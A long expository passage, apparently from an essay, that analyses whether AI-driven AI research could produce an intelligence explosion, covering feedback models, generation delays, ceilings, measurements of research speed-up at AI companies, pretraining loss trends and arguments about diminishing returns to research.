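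The assumption that S is proportional to A is fairly safe when A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, since greater efficiency allows more copies. It is much less safe when A measures how efficiently a developer can train a model to a given level. Progress in training yields better researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. The direction of the error is unclear, but one very good researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, which would strengthen the loop.

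Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that AI does all the research and splits the condition for a runaway into two parts, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. If research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI does 90 percent of them, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 percent, but research can never go more than ten times as fast as before, however efficient the AI becomes. At 99 percent, the limit is a hundred times. Progress can keep accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

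Each part has its own version of r, and Tadepalli proves that both must exceed 1 for an explosion. If the smaller of the two is exactly 1, growth settles at a steady rate.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use Chan and colleagues' values to calculate what would happen if a company moved AI researchers from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share of research effort would only postpone the infinity. To turn the runaway into steady exponential growth, the company would have to keep increasing the share, from 47 percent when A is ten times its starting level to 85 percent when it is a thousand times that level.

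### Delays

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain sped up research at once. In practice, somebody has to train, test and install a new system before it can help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He compares it with the delay in audio feedback. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

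Ord proves that a loop with separate steps reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Even enormous improvements cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a year, so ability stays finite even if each generation squares the ability of the last.

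A minimum generation time seems very likely. It puts Max More's old objection to Vinge in mathematical form. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more. In the faster loop above, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the fifth doubling takes three months and the twenty-first takes less than nine hours. Developers could shorten training, or improve an existing model without starting again, but they would probably still have to wait for some experiments.

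A fixed delay removes the infinity without making growth slow. Li and colleagues put a three-month delay into the equation and used Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β. In the long run, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every six months. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each generation would instead bring the same percentage gain. In that case, growth becomes exponential again once generations stop getting shorter, but at a much higher rate. A loop that doubled ability every three months would raise it 16-fold a year. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress every year, could be dangerous.

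### Ceilings

Good's ceiling on intelligence corresponds to an extra factor in the equation. For ordinary exponential growth,

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)

where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. This is the equation of the logistic curve. While x is far below K, the bracket is almost 1, and when x reaches half of K, the growth rate has fallen by half.

The same bracket can limit a runaway. Growth then speeds up at first, because better software does more research, and slows down when little is left to improve. The size of any explosion depends on K and λ − β.

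Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times (6 to 16 factors of ten) as efficient after AI takes over AI research. One of the paper's authors called these limits "especially speculative" on the forum LessWrong and accepted that the true range could be much wider. The table applies both ends of the assumed range to the two accelerating loops described above.

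| Ceiling on A, compared with its start | Fastest growth with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Fastest growth with λ = 1, β = 0.5 |
|--|--|--|
| A million times | 2.8 times the initial rate | 385 times |
| Ten million billion times | 28 times | 38 million times |

With the slower loop and the lower ceiling, the growth rate never triples, even though r is above 1. That would be important for the industry, but few people would call it an explosion. At the other corner of the table, a 38-million-fold increase in the growth rate would mean doublings in about a second, so delays would limit growth long before the ceiling did.

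Ord combines the two kinds of limit into a sequence. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over and shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. It finally flattens as software approaches its ceiling. On this view, the equations for a runaway describe only the second stage, though ability could rise a long way during it.

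### Telling the curves apart while they happen

The early part of a curve doesn't show whether it will flatten or explode. The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits several curves to these data and finds that, within its model, an S-shaped curve matches them much better than an exponential. But it also warns that forecasts beyond the data cannot in general be validated. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues were reporting that growth had sped up since 2024, with the doubling time shortening from about seven months to about three.

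That acceleration doesn't prove there will be a runaway either. Ord gives the example of monthly growth that rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30. If the pattern continued, growth would accelerate forever without reaching infinity. A singularity depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so a stretch of measurements can only be evidence for or against one.

The choice of measure also matters. Chalmers conceded that his argument could fail if the measure of intelligence were rescaled. Ord's analysis partly resolves this, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too. But growth that is steady on one scale can still be accelerating on another. Some measures can also reach infinity harmlessly. The average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite if it stops making errors on a certain kind of task, and METR's measure behaves similarly.

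Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could notice a runaway. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments. The observer sees every one, knows the initial rate, and only has to choose between steady growth and one particular acceleration, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. They again use Chan and colleagues' values. If each improvement raises A by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes between six and seven months and leaves about ten months before A becomes infinite. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs nine, which takes over 17 months on average and leaves less than two months.

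## AI systems doing AI research, and how much they speed it up

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so Good's loop exists in a partial form. Research involves choosing a question, writing code to investigate it, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI is much better at some of these jobs than at others, but the equations for a runaway represent research as a single quantity.

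### The steps of AI research

By mid-2026, AI was taking part in every step of AI research after the choice of question. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of a model released in July, OpenAI says its researchers used the model to diagnose failures, optimise training systems, run experiments and interpret results. The share of research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold over six months. OpenAI adds that such figures do not measure research progress. A researcher who runs ten agents on the same problem uses ten times as much computing power as with one, but may learn nothing more.

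Of the tasks in AI research, writing code has changed the most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day to its software as before AI. But AI-written code often passes its tests without being good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing solutions that AI agents produced for one popular benchmark. That was in March 2026, and the agents have improved since.

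OpenAI measured the later steps with tests it built from real research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the July models, did much better on them than its predecessor.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|--|--|--|
| Finding faults in research systems | 50% | 68.3% |
| Writing fast low-level code for AI chips | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| Improving the training of a small language model | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| Improving another model after its main training | 38.8% | 50.3% |

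Terra, a smaller and cheaper version, beat Sol on the third task with a score of 14.5 percent, so a gap of a few points means little. In all four tasks, someone other than the model has already decided which problem is worth solving.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a check from outside the companies. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight processors, as fast as they can. Developers of large models have adopted Muon, a training method from the contest, so the work has practical value. According to METR (2026), the contest had credited AI agents with four recent contributions by April 2026. METR warns that the relevant ideas may have been in the agents' training data. Making a published trick work is useful engineering, but it is weak evidence that an agent could have thought of the trick itself.

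Choosing what to investigate is still mostly a human job. In November 2026, METR reported on a test that asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, the work its own researchers do. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why faster tasks don't make research equally fast

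Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 90 days of a 100-day project ten times as fast, those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 10 days would limit the speedup to tenfold, as in Tadepalli's example.

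| Share of work AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | Ten times | A hundred times | Instant |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A company in the middle of the table, with an overall speedup of 5.3 times, can reach 9.2 times either by making its AI ten times faster at the same tasks or by extending it to nine tenths of the work people still do. Improvement on familiar benchmark tasks mostly adds speed, and the share of work AI can do is harder to measure.

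The formula can overestimate the speedup, because people have to check what AI produces and experiments still have to wait for computing power. It can also underestimate the speedup, because researchers can change how they divide their time among tasks. When code takes little effort to write, they can try five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one is best.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate how much this flexibility matters. If coding had been half of the work and all other work had to grow in step with it, the amount of code could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so either researchers can replace other work with code, or much of the new code is worth little. Kwa favours the first explanation and concludes that coding agents alone probably more than double a researcher's output. A standard economic model gives similar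 figures. If coding and other work count equally and can partly replace each other, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding counts for a third, output doubles.

Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The weak assumption is how much the extra code is worth, because a team might test many more ideas and still find hardly any more good ones.

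### Trials and surveys

The best-known experiment on AI and productivity, run by METR in 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

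They were using early 2025 tools, which needed close supervision. When METR (2026) collected new data with later tools, programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4 percent less. These figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers kept out of the experiment any tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

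The slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. Most later figures from inside the companies are self-reports. In an Anthropic survey, users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company introduced in April 2026, put their gain at about fourfold, while a METR survey found a gain of about twofold. METR (2026) notes that the reports behind both figures advise great caution. In the Anthropic survey, 4 out of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it.

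METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind and objected to its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

By November, staff at Anthropic were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the twelvefold gain to eightfold, which is still very large. But nobody knows whether people misjudge their speed in the same way when they use agents that work for hours as they did with assistants that completed lines of code.

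### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon by testing the model directly rather than relying on self-reports. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a January podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may have needed far less time than that, and it failed half of such tasks. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a higher success rate, so it has to assign shorter tasks.

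Newsroom America gives the doubling time of the original series as four months. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year, from not quite five hours to about 39, roughly a working week. Tasks of that length are hard to test because people have to do them first to establish how long they take, and few experts have weeks to spare.

METR therefore rebuilt its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which they had to estimate how long a human would take (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding.

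Progress also depends on what developers train their models to do. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four measures of ability and found that three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on conditions like these. Scores on popular benchmarks may therefore accelerate more than general ability does.

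### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The most thorough attempt to measure the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

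The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

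METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration does not come from faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

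Outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had no stake in a dramatic answer and took no payment, so its judgement deserves some weight, but the public data alone would support a much weaker conclusion.

Few people had expected such a large speed-up so soon. In May the writer Benjamin Todd said in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the industry's usual name for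 Good's loop.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share sale that it "may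 imminently meet" the threshold.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in the assessment.

In Cotra's calculation, models improve through better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and AI speeds up only the software, software progress has to triple for total progress to double from two units to four. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

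Software research needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is not growing any faster, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires a four- to ninefold rise in output. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the necessary gain may be about tenfold after several months at the higher pace, which is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report.

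Cotra says a tenfold gain is more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than giving each one a team of ten.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work counted for two thirds and experiments for one third, the range would fall from 4–9 to 2.8–5.2. Also, by Amdahl's law, if research needed its different kinds of work in fixed proportions, a tenfold gain would be possible only if the work that AI hasn't sped up used to take at most a tenth of researchers' time. Meetings, reading, planning and judging results surely used to take more than that. So either AI already helps a great deal with these, or researchers have found ways to do without some of them, or the true gain is smaller.

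The gain would also be smaller if AI caused less of the doubling than METR believes. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this case in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after the assessment appeared. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company has therefore had a single doubling. Perhaps large-scale training in reasoning caused both, and reached Anthropic later.

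METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the *current* speed to AI, for reasons it could not publish. If a new training method caused the acceleration, the speed should increase once and progress should then be steady, which is roughly what nostalgebraist sees in the sparse public data so far. If AI is driving the research, each better model should raise the speed again.

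### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, a more basic measure, show a sharper change. Developers build a language model mainly by pretraining it to predict text, then training it, mostly through reinforcement learning, to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how well the model has learned from the first stage alone.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a language model's loss is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate". It is 0 if that probability was 100 percent, 0.69 if it was 50 percent, and 2.3 if it was 10 percent. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity,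 is the average over a long text.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to progress in AI, and that most other techniques only harness the intelligence it produces. He proposes that companies use loss as a shared safety measure, and in support he published OpenAI's own loss figures for code from its codebase that it had held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. The table's last column converts each loss into the probability that a model with this loss typically gives to the right token.

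| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 percent |

The steps look small because most tokens in a program are easy to predict, and an average hides the few that require real understanding.

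Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The change is larger than we would expect from ordinary growth in computing power. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute shrinks the loss above some floor by the same proportion, so each increase brings a smaller drop than the last. Steady growth in compute should therefore make the curve flatten.

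The factor of seven partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the second stage of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Part of the later fall therefore only brought OpenAI's regular models to a level it had already reached with a larger one. Spread evenly, the whole fall from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026 would be about 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

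Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that the set of held-out code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the slow years, but it would not explain a drop in 2026. Another possible cause is the proportion of code in the training data, which Raschka expects to bring some gains if set correctly. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else.

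### What caused the fall

If the acceleration is real, AI systems doing research may not be the cause. A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, when the acceleration appears, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had used for earlier models, so it could fix the old problems, apply the accumulated ideas, and then train one or two larger models in quick succession. The dates are consistent with this, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and a very large training run takes about three or four.

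gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that it is the explanation to beat. It has an advantage in that every part of it would have happened without AI's help. A single discovery could look much the same. It should produce one sudden drop rather than a steeper slope, but if a company applies it more fully in each new model, a few data points can't show the difference. Hiring is a less likely cause, because new staff take time to become useful and would hardly speed up progress several times over within months.

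Pachocki's forecast also suggests that AI was not the main cause. He wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", as it had in mathematics. He would hardly have described such advances as still to come if he thought they had caused the fall in 2026. AI may still have helped with the engineering, for example by finding the faults that had held up larger training runs.

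OpenAI would have to publish more than the loss to show that AI caused the change. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates. If the models' loss still fell below the old trend for their compute, better methods would be responsible, and OpenAI could use its records to show whether people or agents had proposed and tested them. OpenAI could also randomly assign some projects to teams with older AI tools, as METR did with programmers, though a company racing its competitors is unlikely to volunteer for this.

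If gw's explanation is right, the curve should flatten again within a few models, as the backlog of human ideas runs out and the spare computing power gets used up. If AI is responsible, the loss should keep falling fast even when computing power grows at its normal rate. Data from other companies would also help test these explanations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. If each company's curve bent after it adopted AI agents, the pattern would be hard to explain by problems particular to OpenAI.

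A fast fall in loss doesn't have to mean equally fast progress in ability. Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse may be happening now, with OpenAI's loss breaking its old trend while two broad indices of ability, ECI and METR's MCI, do not. To explain this, METR suggested in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). This is only a hypothesis, and until somebody explains the gap, it would be a mistake to read the factor of seven as a sevenfold acceleration of AI.

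### From checkable tasks to research judgement

Almost all the evidence of rapid progress comes from tasks with a clear right answer or a score, because developers train the models with reinforcement learning, which needs a signal of success after each attempt. A computer can check within seconds whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but it may take a year to tell whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

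METR's November tests suggest that the skills do not carry over easily. The models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark results, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised and much more work was needed to understand such tasks.

People who expect a faster loop can answer that AI research is unusually easy to check, because loss, training time and cost can all be measured. An agent with poor research taste can still make progress by trying a thousand changes and keeping the three that work, which is how AlphaEvolve improved Google's software. Mathematicians had also thought their subject required taste, and AI has now solved famous problems in it.

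The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because checking a proof takes almost no computing power, while testing an idea for pretraining can require a large training run. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models first and have to judge which results will hold on large ones. The worse their judgement, the more computing power they waste. An agent can fail a thousand times in the NanoGPT contest, but no company can afford that many failed training runs at full size.

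Judgement could nevertheless remain a human job for some time without visibly slowing research down. If it makes up a tenth of the work and AI makes everything else three times as fast, research as a whole goes 2.5 times as fast, and a company's managers would have little reason to notice the part that AI cannot do. If everything else went a hundred times as fast, judgement would take up more than nine tenths of the time.

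## Whether each further improvement is harder to find

If the easiest discoveries come first, AI could do more and more research while progress stayed steady or slowed. This is the most serious objection to a runaway, because it would apply even if machines did every step of the work with excellent judgement. Decades of evidence from human research also support it.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

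The best-known evidence comes from chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The average researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore halved about every ten years, falling to less than an eighteenth of its initial level.

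The economists measured research effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, instead of counting people, so an expensive laboratory machine counts as several researchers. Some of that money also paid for other improvements, such as lower power use, so this method probably exaggerates the fall. But only an enormous error could account for the whole factor of 18, and they found the same pattern in the other industries, products and firms they studied.

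Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips more than 30 million times as dense. It questions whether the next doubling should be expected to take the same effort as the first, since it adds 30 million times as much density. Each researcher now adds far more density than before. This is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't support the case for a runaway, which needs the *percentage* growth rate to rise.

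The philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to research as part of a broader argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and later ones take hours or weeks. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly.

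Improvements become harder to find partly because each new scientist has more to learn, and artificial researchers would avoid this difficulty. But Thorstad thinks the main cause is that the easier problems are solved first, which leaves harder ones for any researcher, human or artificial.

### How much evidence a runaway needs

Thorstad argues that a prediction of accelerating growth through several factors of ten is so unusual that it starts with a low probability, and that its defenders have not given nearly enough evidence to raise that probability. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

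Thorstad finds Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person especially weak because it comes from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. He adds that Turing was exceptional at designing machines, which is different from being exceptionally intelligent. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer without designing a computer.

Thorstad also examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort a given improvement takes. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9, and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might be low because engineers could quickly simplify the first computer copy of a human brain, or train an AI on the whole Library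 of Congress after a much smaller collection. Thorstad finds both ideas plausible. But the gain from first reading the Library of Congress can't be repeated, and neither gain shows how hard the next thousandfold improvement would be.

This is a good criticism of Bostrom's steepest curves, but it is less effective against more modest claims, which need less evidence. Thorstad thinks even steady exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. A period in which AI research goes a few times faster would be much less extraordinary, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is already some evidence for that.

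### Chollet's linear science

Chollet (2012), the creator of the neural-network library Keras, makes a more radical argument in *The Singularity is not coming*: science advances at a constant rate even though its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet he thinks physics advanced no more from 1940 to 1990 than in the 50 years before, and perhaps slightly less. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while libraries of algorithms were only a few times better.

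He illustrates the reason with a simulation of a new field that contains 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

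Chollet's own numbers don't support his conclusion that discovery gets exponentially harder. Exponential decline would mean the same percentage fall each time, but the second researcher achieves 61 percent less than the first, and the third only 21 percent less than the second. The simulation also assumes that the field will run out of discoveries. Its 100 discoveries have a total impact of about 5,000, and the first three researchers account for more than a quarter of that.

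Chollet's model of a self-improving AI has the same built-in limit. Each discovery speeds up the AI but is smaller than the last by a constant factor, so the AI's total knowledge can never pass a fixed level. Its speed levels off too, and it then makes ever smaller discoveries at a steady pace until progress almost stops. Chollet admits that growth could look exponential at first if there are many large discoveries to make. New fields would supply fresh discoveries, but he assumes that these get harder to find in the same way.

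The model implies that a runaway must end if the supply of large discoveries is finite, which few people dispute. We can't use it to estimate how far AI would get first. Chollet had no data for the model and told his readers to treat it as something from a random blog.

Chollet repeated the claim in 2017, writing that scientific progress was "measurably linear" and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky answered the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracies for the slow pace and expected a single machine mind to avoid their mistakes. He gave little evidence for this explanation, and it fits the chip industry badly, since the companies that kept Moore's law going were hardly paralysed by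 bureaucracy.

Yudkowsky's better reply is that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time, which Chollet said no complex system could do. People met shortages of one input after another and found ways around them. This growth is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' findings, because the economy kept adding people, researchers and machines, and it shows that increasing effort can make up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

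Mathematics has also changed since 2017. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. By November 2026, according to his Computational Complexity post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), AI was finding proofs itself, including one for the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Evidently AI could find some proofs that had been too hard for people, but it is unclear how many of these remain.

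### When the results pay for more research

Thorstad's pond has a fixed number of anglers. If each fish caught brought in more anglers, each angler would still catch fewer as the fish got harder to catch, but the total catch could rise faster and faster if the number of anglers grew quickly enough. In an automated loop, the fish are improvements to AI software, and the anglers are AI researchers that run on that software. More efficient software lets the same computers run more of these researchers.

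Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but its figures suggest surprisingly high returns to research. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort thus came with about five doublings of density, which would put the returns to research, *r*, at about 5. A feedback loop needs an *r* above 1 to speed up, so chip progress would be explosive if each doubling of density also doubled research effort.

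That conclusion overstates *r*, because the 18-fold figure leaves out the help researchers got from better computers and design programs. If their tools had made each of them 100 times as productive, effective effort would have grown 1,800-fold, or nearly 11 doublings, and *r* would be about 2. Nobody knows how large the correction should be. Machines that replaced the researchers would have to do the work of both the people and their tools, so the lower value of *r* is closer to the relevant one.

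The loop can therefore accelerate even as the yield per researcher falls. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but research effort also compounds over those rounds, and the loop accelerates if effort grows faster than productivity falls.

### Yudkowsky's returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what happens when a mind uses the results of its thinking to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A fission reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1.

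Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from later decays instead of appearing at once. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, but it illustrates well why the returns and the length of the cycle both matter. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when the reaction would become self-sustaining, but nobody understands self-improving AI well enough to do the same.

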